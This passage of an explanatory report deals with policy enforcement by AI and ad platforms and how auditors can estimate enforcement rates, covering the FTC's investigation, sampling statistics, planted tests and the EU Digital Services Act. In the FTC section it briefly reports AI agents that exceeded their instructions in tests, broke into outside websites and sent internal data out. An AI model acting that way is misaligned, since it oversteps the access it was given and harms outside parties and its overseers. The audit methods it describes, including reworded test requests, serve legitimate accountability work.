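This trade is part of a recent rise in cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents had increased markedly since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency did not say how many had turned to resellers after a ban. Some may never have had an account of their own, because the service was unavailable in their country or they wanted to stay anonymous.

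One sign of resale is an account that sends requests around the clock, in many languages and on unrelated subjects, because it probably doesn't belong to one person. But a legitimate business with customers in many countries can produce the same pattern through the API. The AI company therefore has to find out who the customer is, and a classifier that reads one message at a time isn't enough for that.

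### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A ban is sometimes the wrong response, or at least not enough. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account for content about violence, and the company banned it. In February 2026, the account's user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

OpenAI confirmed after the attack that it had considered referring the account to the Canadian police but decided against it because it had found no credible or imminent plan to seriously harm others. According to The Wall Street Journal, some employees had wanted to alert the police. OpenAI also discovered after the shooting that the same person had opened a second account, which its systems for recognising banned users had missed.

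This would count as a success by the measures used for advertising, because OpenAI detected the violation, judged it correctly and removed the account. Removing a scammer's advertising account stops the scam, at least until the scammer finds another account. But someone planning violence doesn't need a chatbot to carry it out, and after a ban the company can no longer see what that person is writing unless they open a new account and the company recognises it.

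It is much less clear that OpenAI should have known what would happen. Many people write about violence because they are working on a novel, are angry or are afraid of their own thoughts. If one flagged user in 1,000 went on to attack someone, a company that referred every flagged user to the police would send officers to 999 other people for each attacker. Some of those visits would do serious harm, and people who needed help might stop confiding in a chatbot. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the real rate is close to one in 1,000.

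OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for referrals and would now report an account like this one. The change will probably also produce more referrals of harmless people. To judge whether the change was worthwhile, the public would need to know how many accounts OpenAI bans, how many it refers, and what the police find.

### The case for limited enforcement

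Privacy is one good reason for AI companies not to investigate everything that looks suspicious. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and closer monitoring means more software and employees examine those conversations. Stored conversations can also leak. According to Brinsa, OpenAI said in September 2026 that its agents had sent data from internal systems to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. OpenAI had kept those images for training and testing, but records kept for enforcement would be at risk of similar accidents.

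Privacy is a better argument against reading more conversations than against publishing better statistics. A company could report what share of a sample broke its rules without revealing anyone's messages. It may still prefer not to, because a high share would embarrass it and violators could learn from a detailed breakdown which rules it enforces poorly.

Wrongful bans are another concern, and their harm depends on the customer. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays can go elsewhere, but a company that has built its product on an AI model could lose its business overnight. Suppose a tutoring service has 10,000 students and 20 of them use it to generate threats. Banning the service would stop those 20 but also cut off the other 9,980. It makes more sense to block the threats and ask the service to deal with the students. This is a defensible reason to enforce the same rule differently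 in the AI company's own app, where such behaviour would justify a ban.

Lawful dual use, meaning lawful work whose methods could also be used for harm, is the hardest of these problems. Anthropic's policy explicitly allows security research on systems that users own, have permission to test, or can test under a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting weaknesses. These researchers ask for many of the same things as criminals. A classifier strict enough to stop nearly all attackers would also stop many defenders, who would then find fewer weaknesses before attackers did.

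Verified access reduces this conflict but gives violators a new target, because an approved account comes with fewer blocks and is therefore worth more to a reseller than an ordinary one. So the company has to keep checking who is using the account after approving its owner.

### What the US Federal Trade Commission is investigating

A regulator can demand records that researchers never see. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The investigation began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

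On 14 October, the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. It publicly confirmed the demands but did not release them. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report based on a person familiar with the matter, describes demands of more than 50 pages each, covering records on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and documents on privacy policies. The same source said that the FTC planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations later. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

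The incidents that drew attention to the companies mostly involved AI agents that exceeded their instructions during tests and broke into outside websites. They did not involve customers breaking a usage policy. The request for both safeguard records and marketing materials is still relevant to usage policies because it would let the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

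American law prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. As Brinsa summarises the tests, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters, and a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A general fear of AI would not be enough to show that a practice is deceptive or unfair.

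Under these tests, most of a usage policy is hard to use against the company that wrote it. "You may not use our product for fraud" restricts customers without promising that the company will catch every fraudster. Other sentences describe the company's own conduct, as when Anthropic states that its Safeguards Team uses detection and monitoring to enforce the policy and that the company will report child abuse material it detects. A company that made such statements without a working system could be deceiving its customers. Deception would be much harder to show if the system worked but missed many violations, unless the company had claimed a success rate it could not support.

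The FTC has asked about such claims before. In an earlier investigation of ChatGPT, it asked OpenAI for all its advertisements and public statements about its products' capabilities and accuracy, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025).

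A separate FTC proposal from July 2026 would treat secretly steering a model's answers towards a company's own aims as possible deception, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* reports that the proposal cites Anthropic's marketing, which describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". The proposal concerns accuracy and does not accuse Anthropic of failing to enforce its usage policy.

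Eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on the same day that the FTC sent its demands. According to Curi, they allege that the company misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The FTC had not accused OpenAI or Anthropic of breaking the law when it sent the demands. It also plans to send a request to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and investigated one of OpenAI's incidents, so some evidence may come from outside the companies.

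## How an outsider can estimate an enforcement rate

The FTC can order a company to hand over its records, but researchers, journalists and campaigners usually have to work from what they can see. They can sometimes see an enforcer act, for instance when an ad disappears, but the total number of violations is harder to find because it includes those nobody noticed.

Auditors can estimate an enforcement rate in several ways. Each method tends to err in a particular direction, so even when auditors can't remove the error, they can often tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

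### Drawing a random sample

In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance of selection. If *x* of the *n* items in the sample break a rule, the best estimate of prevalence is *p* = *x*/*n*, and the 95% interval around it is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If an auditor repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true prevalence.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualized images of children in a sample of 20,000 images made by Grok. That is 0.505%, with an interval of 0.41% to 0.60%. Grok had made about 4.6 million images, so probably between 19,000 and 28,000 of them were sexualized images of children. The published figure of 23,338 is more precise than the sample can support. For sexualized images of all kinds, the interval is proportionally much narrower, at 64.3% to 65.6%, so mistakes in classifying the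 images matter much more than chance.

The auditor can estimate an enforcement rate from the same sample by checking later which violations are gone. By 15 January, 72 of the 101 violating images had disappeared, or 71%, with an interval of about 62% to 80%. The interval is wide because it depends on the 101 violations, not the 20,000 images. To halve its width, the nonprofit would have needed about 400 violations, which means sampling about 80,000 images.

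The main bias comes from items that disappear before the auditor draws the sample. If X had already removed 50 violating images that would otherwise have been in the sample, its removal rate would have been 122 out of 151, or 81%. Auditors can reduce this error by copying items as soon as they appear, as Le Pochat and colleagues tried to do with Facebook's ads.

When violations are rare, reviewers of a simple random sample spend most of their time on items that don't violate the policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest deals with this. Software scores each item for risk, and the system picks risky items more often. To correct for the oversampling, it weights each sampled item by 1 divided by its chance of selection.

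Suppose a platform has 10,000 ads, of which an auditor's software rates 500 as risky and 9,500 as safe. The auditor reads 250 of each and finds 100 violations among the risky ads and one among the safe ones. Each risky ad in the sample represents two ads and each safe one represents 38, so the estimate is 100 × 2 + 1 × 38 = 238 violations, or 2.4% of all ads. A simple random sample of 500 ads would have contained only about 12 violations. The estimate is sensitive to the number of violations found among the safe ads. It would have been 200 if the auditor had found none there, and 314 if the auditor had found three.

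Pinterest also counts views instead of items, so a violation that a million people saw counts for more than one that nobody saw. This can change an enforcement rate a lot. A platform may remove nine scam ads out of ten, but users may have seen the tenth more often than the other nine together. Outsiders seldom know how many views each item received.

### Correcting for the software's mistakes

Auditors who can't label everything by hand let software do it, and they then have to allow for its mistakes. Two numbers describe these. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of permitted items that the software correctly leaves alone. The flagged items consist of the violations it caught and the permitted items it flagged by mistake:

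observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving this for the true prevalence gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct for imperfect medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain this use in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to language models that judge other models' answers.

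The Center for Countering Digital Hate reported only a combined score for its tool, so the tool's sensitivity and specificity are unknown. The tool classified 65% of images as sexualized. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 95%, the corrected share would be (0.65 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.60/0.90, or about 67%. The correction is small because the false positives and false negatives partly cancel out.

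The same tool would be useless for a rare category. A tool with 95% specificity would flag about 1,000 of the 20,000 images even if none showed a child. If it flagged only 100 images (0.5%), the formula would give a prevalence of −5%. Edwards and colleagues explain that such an impossible result means the assumed error rates can't be right for that sample. The specificity would have to be at least 99.5%, and at exactly 99.5%, all 100 flags could be mistakes. The figure for children is credible only because people checked the flagged images by hand.

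To find violations that the software missed, someone has to check a sample of the unflagged items too. Suppose the nonprofit had checked 2,000 of the roughly 19,900 unflagged images and found two more images of children. Each would represent about ten unflagged images, so the estimated number in the full sample would rise from 101 to about 121, and the estimate for all of X would rise from 23,000 to about 28,000.

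The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the error rates used in it. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) measured these rates for software that looks for security flaws in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. In a hand-checked set of 200 skills, the software caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones and passed 129 of the 137 harmless ones. With these rates, the correction raises an observed prevalence of 26.1% only to 26.5%.

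In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but the estimate of specificity came from only 32 people, one of whom had falsely tested positive. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate, the true prevalence could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. An auditor who checks a classifier against 30 permitted conversations would have the same problem.

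AI judges can also miss most violations. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in the work of AI agents that handled transactions. If such a judge flags 10% of conversations and every flag is correct, about 50% of the conversations contain defects. In one set of conversations, the judge flagged nothing. Either there were no defects or it couldn't recognise them, and only people who read some of the conversations could tell which.

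### Allowing for violations that look clean

Even a perfect judge can't recognise a violation that the auditor never receives. If a share *c* of violating pages looks clean to the auditor because of cloaking, then

observed = (1 − *c*) × true, so true = observed / (1 − *c*)

If an auditor finds violations behind 2% of ads and *c* is 0.6, the true prevalence is 0.02/(1 − 0.6), or 5%. The result depends heavily on *c*, since the same 2% would imply a prevalence of 4% if *c* were 0.5 and 10% if it were 0.8.

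To estimate *c*, the auditor can reopen a sample of the apparently clean pages from devices that look more like those of ordinary users. Suppose a crawler checks 10,000 ads and finds 200 violations. Volunteers then open 500 of the remaining 9,800 on their own phones at home and find that 15, or 3%, lead to scams. This suggests about 294 hidden violations and a *c* of 294/494, or roughly 0.6. A page that really changed between the two visits would look like cloaking, so the auditor also needs repeat visits of the kind PARALLAX makes. This *c* is probably still too low, because some cloakers will show the volunteers a clean page too.

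Cloaking also makes enforcement look better than it is, because pages hidden from the auditor are often hidden from the platform too. For example, an auditor might see only 200 of 500 violations, and the platform might remove 100 of those and 15 of the other 300. The auditor would report an enforcement rate of 50%, but the true rate would be 23% (115 out of 500).

### Planting violations

In a planted test, the auditor knows how many violations there are because the auditor made them. This also works for chatbots and ad review, where outsiders can't draw a sample of what other people submitted. If the enforcer misses *x* of *n* planted items, its enforcement rate for items of that kind is 1 − *x*/*n*. For such small samples, the Wilson interval, which Matias and colleagues used, is more reliable than the simpler formula. At 95%, the limits for the share of misses are

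(*x* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84)

In the 2022 test of ads that threatened election workers, Facebook approved 15 of 20. The formula gives an interval of 53% to 89% for the approval rate, so Facebook's enforcement rate for ads like these was probably between 11% and 47%. The same formula works for wrongful rejections. Facebook rejected 10 of the 238 harmless ads that Matias and colleagues submitted, which gives an interval of 2.3% to 7.6%.

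An enforcer that catches all *n* planted violations may still miss others, but its true miss rate is probably below 3/*n*. If the true rate were 3/*n* or higher, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* tests would be about 5% or less. After 30 planted violations and no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 violations with no misses. The same rule applies to other mistakes, such as wrongful rejections. Google rejected none of 239 harmless ads, so its rate of wrongful rejections was probably below 1.3%.

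A tester can learn a lot from a small sample when every attempt has the same result. Narayanan and Lee report that in the test of American mobile carriers, all 30 attempts to move a phone number at the three largest carriers succeeded, so those carriers probably stopped fewer than one such attempt in ten.

These limits assume that the tests are independent. If an auditor submits the same ad 100 times and the platform recognises copies, the 100 decisions may be one decision repeated. The planted items should therefore differ about as much as real violations do.

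The main bias of planted tests is to overstate enforcement against skilled evaders. Auditors tend to write obvious violations and usually submit each one once. A scammer whose ad is rejected will change it and try again. If a platform stops 90% of attempts, someone who tries 20 different versions has an 88% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9²⁰). New test accounts may also attract more suspicion than the old or stolen accounts that professionals buy.

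Even without repeated attempts, an estimate can be misleading if violators differ in skill. Suppose the platform stops 90% of plain violations but only 20% of skilled ones, and 40% of violations are skilled. The true rate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%, but an auditor who planted only plain violations would report 90%. *PhishFarm* avoided this problem by planting pages with and without cloaking and reporting the results separately.

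A test can also make enforcement look weaker than it is. Some services act only after an account has broken the rules several times, so a tester who sends one request per account would never see a ban.

Planted tests take time and can put testers at risk. Narayanan and Lee needed 40 hours for 50 phone calls. They chose only large companies because an audit could overburden a firm with one employee. Matias and colleagues used software to write their ads and to calculate in advance how many they needed, about 240 for each main comparison. They also advise test designers to consider encrypted messages, since a platform may be able to read what testers send each other.

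### Comparing two lists

Sometimes two groups search for violations independently, for example a newspaper and a university that both collect scam ads. If they found *a* and *b* violations, with *m* in common, the total is approximately

total = *a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose the newspaper found 400 scam ads, the university found 300, and 60 were on both lists. The university found 60 of the newspaper's 400, or 15%. If it found the same share of all scam ads, its 300 are 15% of the total, so the total is 2,000. Chance alone gives this estimate a range of about 1,600 to 2,400. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

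The formula assumes that an ad on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice, an ad that says "guaranteed profit" is easy for everyone to find, while one in a rare language is hard for everyone. The lists then overlap too much, and the estimate is too low. The same counts could come from a much larger total:

| | Scam ads | Newspaper finds | University finds | Both find |
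|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 400 | 160 | 120 | 48 |
| Hard to find | 3,600 | 240 | 180 | 12 |
| Total | 4,000 | 400 | 300 | 60 |

Here the true number is 4,000, twice the estimate. An auditor who can tell the two kinds of ad apart can get the right answer by applying the formula to each kind and adding the results, 160 × 120/48 = 400 and 240 × 180/12 = 3,600.

The estimate will instead be far too high if the newspaper searches only English ads and the university mostly Arabic ones, because they will find few of the same ads. It will also be too high if they don't recognise two slightly different copies as the same ad.

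This method is especially useful when one of the lists contains the platform's own removals. Suppose the platform removed 400 scam ads, and an auditor searching independently found 300, of which the platform had removed 60. The enforcement rate is then about 60/300, or 20%, and the auditor doesn't need to know about the other 340 removals. But if the scams that are easy for the auditor to find are also easy for the platform to find, 20% is too high. In the table's example, the true rate would be 400 out of 4,000, or 10%.

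If the platform deletes what particular searches turn up, as Meta did in Japan, the auditor also has to use other search terms.

### What only the company can supply

None of these methods can count the violations that a company stopped before anyone else could see them. The full enforcement rate is

rate = (blocked + removed later) / (blocked + all that got through)

If 100 forbidden ads appear on a platform and it later removes 30 of them, an outsider would measure an enforcement rate of 30%. If the platform had also blocked 900 in ad review, the full rate would be 930 out of 1,000, or 93%. But the 900 blocked attempts could come from 90 people who each tried ten times and then gave up. Counting each of those people once would make the rate 120 out of 190, or 63%.

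Total volume is often secret as well. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, mention that TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. It was unclear how many AI-generated videos were on the platform in total, so outsiders can't tell whether TikTok labelled nearly all of them or a tenth.

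Companies can produce such numbers. Pinterest has estimated the prevalence of several kinds of violation every day for over a year, though it keeps the levels for sensitive policies confidential. Labelling with language models costs less than a tenth as much as human review. According to Dobi and colleagues, prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, so outsiders can't use the number of reports as a substitute.

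An auditor can check a company's figures by sending test requests and looking for them in the company's log. If the auditor sent 200 forbidden requests, the service refused 180, and the log shows only 150 of those refusals, the log is incomplete. The auditor can also examine a random sample of the log, using self-generated random numbers so that the company can't choose convenient cases. The sample should include blocked requests, because some of them will turn out to have been permitted by the policy.

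Totals are easier to check when the output is public, as it was with Grok's images on X. For private services, an auditor could compare the reported number of requests with billing records.

An outsider also needs to check how a platform defines a violation. Gurley and Allen (2026) give an example in *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity*, a report for Ofcom based on interviews with people who have worked on ad fraud and online safety. In their example, a platform bans ads for "ad farms", websites that exist only to show advertising. The public rule doesn't define them, but an internal rule might count any site where ads fill at least 30% of the page. If the platform raised that threshold to 80%, the number of violations it counted would fall without any change in what users saw.

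Interviewees therefore suggested giving regulators, auditors and researchers the full history of the definitions and reviewers' guidelines, and a set of ads with the decisions on them. An auditor could then apply last year's definition to this year's ads. Interviewees also wanted platforms to publish random samples of ads, weighted by views and by revenue. Anyone could then estimate prevalence without relying on the company's judgment of what breaks the rules.

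### Keeping the test hidden and changing it

A company that knows which items are in a test can fix those and nothing else. It may do this without intending to cheat, because engineers work on the failures people show them. Auditors should therefore publish their method and results but keep most of the test items secret.

A chatbot provider receives every test prompt and may store it, so an auditor has to assume that a prompt is no longer secret once it has been used. Writing a completely new set each time avoids reusing exposed prompts, but it makes it hard to compare one year with the next, since the new prompts may be easier or harder.

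A reasonable compromise is to write a large pool of items at the start, then draw half of each round's test at random from the unused items and repeat the other half from the previous round. Suppose the service stops 95 of 100 repeated items but only 60 of 100 unused ones. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance between random samples from the same pool, so the service has probably adapted to the repeated items. The 60% is then the better estimate of the enforcement rate for ordinary users.

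Over several years, even the unused items will go out of date as violators change their methods. The auditor can add new items but should report them separately until there are results from at least two rounds.

### What European law lets researchers see

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives some outsiders a right to data. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population uses each month. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), these services must assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

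Article 40 provides two kinds of access to data. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a regulator can request data, including non-public data, to study systemic risks and whether the company's measures against them are adequate. An enforcement rate is clearly relevant to such research. Article 40(12) covers more researchers, including those at nonprofits, but only gives them access to data already public on the service.

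On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT was now a "very large online search engine" under the Act and had until January 2027 to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function are only part of its users there. It is uncertain whether the rules cover ordinary chats that don't search the web, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess.

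That uncertainty matters a lot for usage policies, because someone who wants help with fraud may never use the search function. Article 40(12) won't help much, since most chats are private. An auditor who wants a random sample of conversations, or the number of requests that OpenAI blocked, will probably have to use Article 40(4) and persuade the authorities that it covers ordinary chats. Ads will be easier to study, because OpenAI will have to publish a database of the ads it shows in ChatGPT.

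The annual audits required by the law are no substitute for this. Companies hire their own auditors, but the auditors can still find against them. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. But they also note that the audit reports assess companies against the risks named in the law and don't establish whether users are safe.

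A right to data is also of little use if the company ignores it. In June 2025 AlgorithmWatch asked X for data under Article 40(12) to detect accounts that promote "nudify" apps, which make sexual images of people without their consent. According to Marsh, the organisation's head of tech research, X replied that the application failed to show a connection to systemic risks in the EU. The DSA Data Access Collaboratory, which tracks such requests, found that X had sent identical text to many other applicants. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and later wrote to individual employees, but received no answer.

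This is AlgorithmWatch's account, but the identical refusals make it unlikely that X seriously assessed each request. Other companies responded better. Marsh found it fairly easy to get data from Apple's and Google's app stores, whereas Meta's official tool came with burdensome rules, some of which made it harder to report violations.

At the end of 2025, about six months after AlgorithmWatch's request, the Commission fined X €120 million, in part for failing to give researchers access to public data. Six months is a long time for a study of accounts that can disappear overnight. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

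### Protecting people who test without permission

Auditors without a right to data have to collect it themselves, and companies can ban or sue them for doing so. In 2023, Musk filed a lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate over a study of hate speech, arguing that the nonprofit had collected data from X illegally. A court dismissed the case, but Conger and colleagues reported in January 2026 that an appeal was pending. A small nonprofit that expects years of legal costs, even if it wins, may avoid such research.

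Usage policies create a similar risk for people who test chatbots. Anthropic bans getting around its safeguards and using several accounts to avoid detection, so a realistic test of how it treats skilled violators would break its rules unless the tester had permission.

Researchers have proposed a safe harbour for this work. A company would promise not to sue or ban people who test its service in good faith, provided they follow rules such as protecting users' privacy and reporting dangerous flaws before publishing them. Software companies have made similar promises to people who look for security flaws. An honest company loses little by making such a promise, although violators who get caught may claim that they were doing research.

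To prevent such claims without revealing the test accounts, auditors could give a lawyer a list of them before the test begins. If the company banned one of these accounts, the lawyer could confirm afterwards that it was on the list, and the company would restore it. The company would know that an audit might be taking place, but not which accounts were part of it.

A company's promise can't protect testers from the criminal law. Sexual images of children are illegal in many countries, even if a researcher makes them to test a filter. Either the law would have to authorise particular testers, or the auditor would have to rely on company records and on specialist organisations that are legally allowed to handle such material. If companies refuse to protect testers, a law could stop them from enforcing terms that forbid good-faith audits.

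### A minimum audit of an AI service

Suppose auditors want to know how well a chatbot provider enforces its ban on fake reviews. A useful audit would need at least the following steps:

1. **Fix the definitions.** The auditors save a copy of the policy and write down which requests break it. They also decide what counts as enforcement, for example a refusal, a warning or a ban within 30 days.
2. **Plant 300 forbidden requests.** They send 100 plain requests, 100 that they reword after each refusal, and 100 that use methods from published reports of real misuse. Half of each group goes through the app and half through the API. With 100 requests in a group, the result is accurate to within about 10 percentage points.
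3. **Send 300 permitted requests that look similar.** A customer who wants help reviewing a toaster they own should get it. If the service refuses none of these requests, its rate of wrongful refusals for them is probably below 1%.
4. **Label the answers by hand.** Two people judge all 600 answers without knowing which group they came from. With so few answers, there is no need for an AI judge whose mistakes the auditors would have to correct.
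5. **Sample real conversations.** Using the auditors' random numbers, the company draws 20,000 conversations, including ones it blocked, and removes personal details. If 0.5% of them break the rule, the sample will contain about 100 violations, enough to estimate the enforcement rate to within about 10 points. Weighted sampling can reduce how much people have to read.
6. **Check the company's records.** The auditors look for their planted requests in the logs and ask for any changes to the internal definition of a fake review.
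7. **Repeat the test.** Half of the planted requests are new each time, and the report gives the results for old and new ones separately.

Auditors can carry out the first four steps without the company's help, though they risk losing their accounts. If the company refuses to provide the conversations, auditors can still publish how often it stopped each kind of planted request. They shouldn't call that its enforcement rate, because they don't know what share of real violators disguise their requests.

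## Which enforcement designs make evasion harder

A company can have a high enforcement rate and still not discourage anyone. If it bans a scammer every week and the scammer opens a new account each time, the scams will continue as long as each account earns more than it costs. To compare enforcement designs, it therefore helps to start with the violator's profit.

### The evader's sums

Suppose an evader earns the same amount every day until a ban, then opens a new account. The profit from each account is

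profit = daily income × days before the ban − cost of a new account

In an invented example, a person earns $50 a day from an account that costs $10, and the platform bans each account after four days. Each account makes a profit of $190. The platform would ban this person about 91 times a year, and the person would still make more than $17,000.

| | Days before the ban | Cost of a new account | Profit per account |
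|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | $10 | $190 |
| Faster detection | 0.2 | $10 | $0 |
| Costlier re-entry | 4 | $200 | $0 |
| Some of both | 1 | $50 | $0 |

To end the profit with a single measure, the platform would have to ban each account within about five hours or make a new account 20 times as expensive. Combining faster bans with a higher price would require much less of each. The higher price also falls mainly on violators, because an honest advertiser pays the $50 once and someone who is banned every day pays it every day.

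The number of days an account lasts has to be an average that includes the accounts the platform is slow to find. If nine accounts out of ten last an hour and the tenth lasts 40 days, the average is about four days, and the evader earns as much as if each account had lasted that long. Yet the platform could truthfully report that it typically bans scammers within an hour.

Some frauds make their money quickly rather than earning a steady daily income. One of Gurley and Allen's interviewees said that illegal sellers want "1000 highly targeted views in 10 minutes" and then disappear. A ban after five hours would come too late to affect such a seller, so the platform has to act before the first ad runs or limit what new accounts can do.

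In July 2026, the Integrity Institute, an organisation of online safety professionals, published a report by Gurley and Allen that names eight expert interviewees. The interviewees thought that platforms should aim to make fraud "not worth the effort". They also said that fraudsters try several platforms and choose the easiest, so a platform mainly has to be harder to abuse than its competitors. If a scam earns $100 per account elsewhere, a platform can make the scammer leave by pushing the profit below $100. That solves the platform's problem, but the public gains little if the scam moves to another platform.

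Ofcom commissioned the report while preparing its draft *Fraudulent Advertising Code of Practice for Category 1 services* (2026), which covers the largest social media platforms. A similar draft covers search engines. PPC Land's *Ofcom proposes scam ad code as UK loses 200m a year* (2026) counts nearly 40 proposed measures. Consultation closed on 2 October, and Ofcom plans to publish its decisions by mid-2027. According to Ofcom, no major platform has all the measures in place yet. The interviews and the draft are therefore good evidence of what practitioners and the regulator think would work, but not of how well the measures work in practice.

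### Checking ads again after approval

A review before an ad runs can cover only what the advertiser has already submitted. Gurley and Allen describe "swapping", in which an advertiser gets an acceptable ad approved and then replaces the ad or the page it links to. An honest advertiser's ad can also become harmful if someone takes over the website it links to. A crawler that visited only once would miss these changes, even if nobody could recognise it.

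Platforms can catch more bad ads by checking ads again while they are running. If each check has a probability *q* of catching a bad ad, independently of the others, the platform needs 1/*q* checks on average to catch it. With one check a day and a *q* of 50%, the ad lasts two days on average. If cloaking reduces *q* to 10%, it lasts ten.

Checking a website more often won't necessarily expose cloaking. If the site recognises the crawler's network address on the first check, it will recognise it on the second, so the second check may add nothing. Repeated checks work well against swapping, but against cloaking they also need a crawler that is harder to recognise.

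Under Ofcom's draft, platforms would repeat their checks on an advertising account when its details change or when they have reason to doubt an earlier result. This would help with stolen accounts, but a swapped page may not change any of the account's details. Ofcom also says in *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 4* (2026) that platforms should not rely only on user reports to find suspicious ads. It planned a separate consultation on automated detection.

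How far to follow a link depends partly on the resources it takes. According to Gurley and Allen's interviewees, platforms tend to check the page an ad links to but not the rest of the purchase. A customer who receives a counterfeit two weeks later often can't find the ad to report it. The interviewees suggested letting users look up ads they had seen. This would make reporting possible but require platforms to keep more records of what people viewed.

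### Looking from users' own devices

Instead of only sending crawlers that imitate ordinary visitors, a platform could ask users' own browsers to help it detect cloaking.

When the crawler reviewed a page, it would calculate a digest, a short code that summarises the content, and attach it to the ad's link. When a user clicked the link, the browser would calculate the digest of the page it received. If the two digests differed by much, the browser could warn the user or report the difference to the platform. A cloaker would then have to show users and the crawler nearly the same page, which would defeat the purpose of cloaking.

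How much privacy users lose depends on what the browser sends. The platform already knows which ad the user clicked, so a report that the page didn't match reveals little more. But pages can contain a name, an order or a bank balance, and a detailed digest might reveal some of that. Browsers should therefore take part only with the user's consent, leave out pages that require a login and send as little as possible.

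False reports are a harder problem. An honest page can be reported because it changed between the review and the click, and a shop could send fake reports to get a competitor's ads removed. If the platform revisits the page to confirm a report, the cloaker may show it the harmless version again. If the platform relies on users' reports alone, it needs enough of them from unrelated people to outnumber the fakes, and a scam aimed at 1,000 people may never produce that many.

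### Making it harder to come back

Ofcom wants platforms to make two identity checks before a new account's first ad can reach anyone in Britain. Platforms would verify that the account holder works for or represents whoever the ads promote, and that they have not already banned this person. *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 3* (2026) gives examples of how to do the first check. A platform could send a passcode to an email address at the company's own domain, ask the advertiser to add a code to the domain's settings, or confirm that a payment card belongs to the company.

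An impersonator would find these checks hard to pass, but a fraudulent company with its own website and bank account would not. Gurley and Allen describe companies that have real employees and sell counterfeits. The checks can still make it harder for such a company to return after a ban, because it may need a new name, domain and card.

Platforms recognise returning violators mainly by matching devices, network addresses, payment details and patterns in email addresses. The interviewees believed repeat offenders posted most fraudulent ads, and they recommended refusing prepaid cards and other disposable payment methods. They also thought platforms were too lenient. Some accounts stayed open after posting 15 fraudulent items, although a single piece of plainly illegal content would have led to a ban.

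The best evidence that identity checks help comes from Meta's tests in places such as Taiwan, where verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%. The tests also show that many scammers pass the checks or find another way in.

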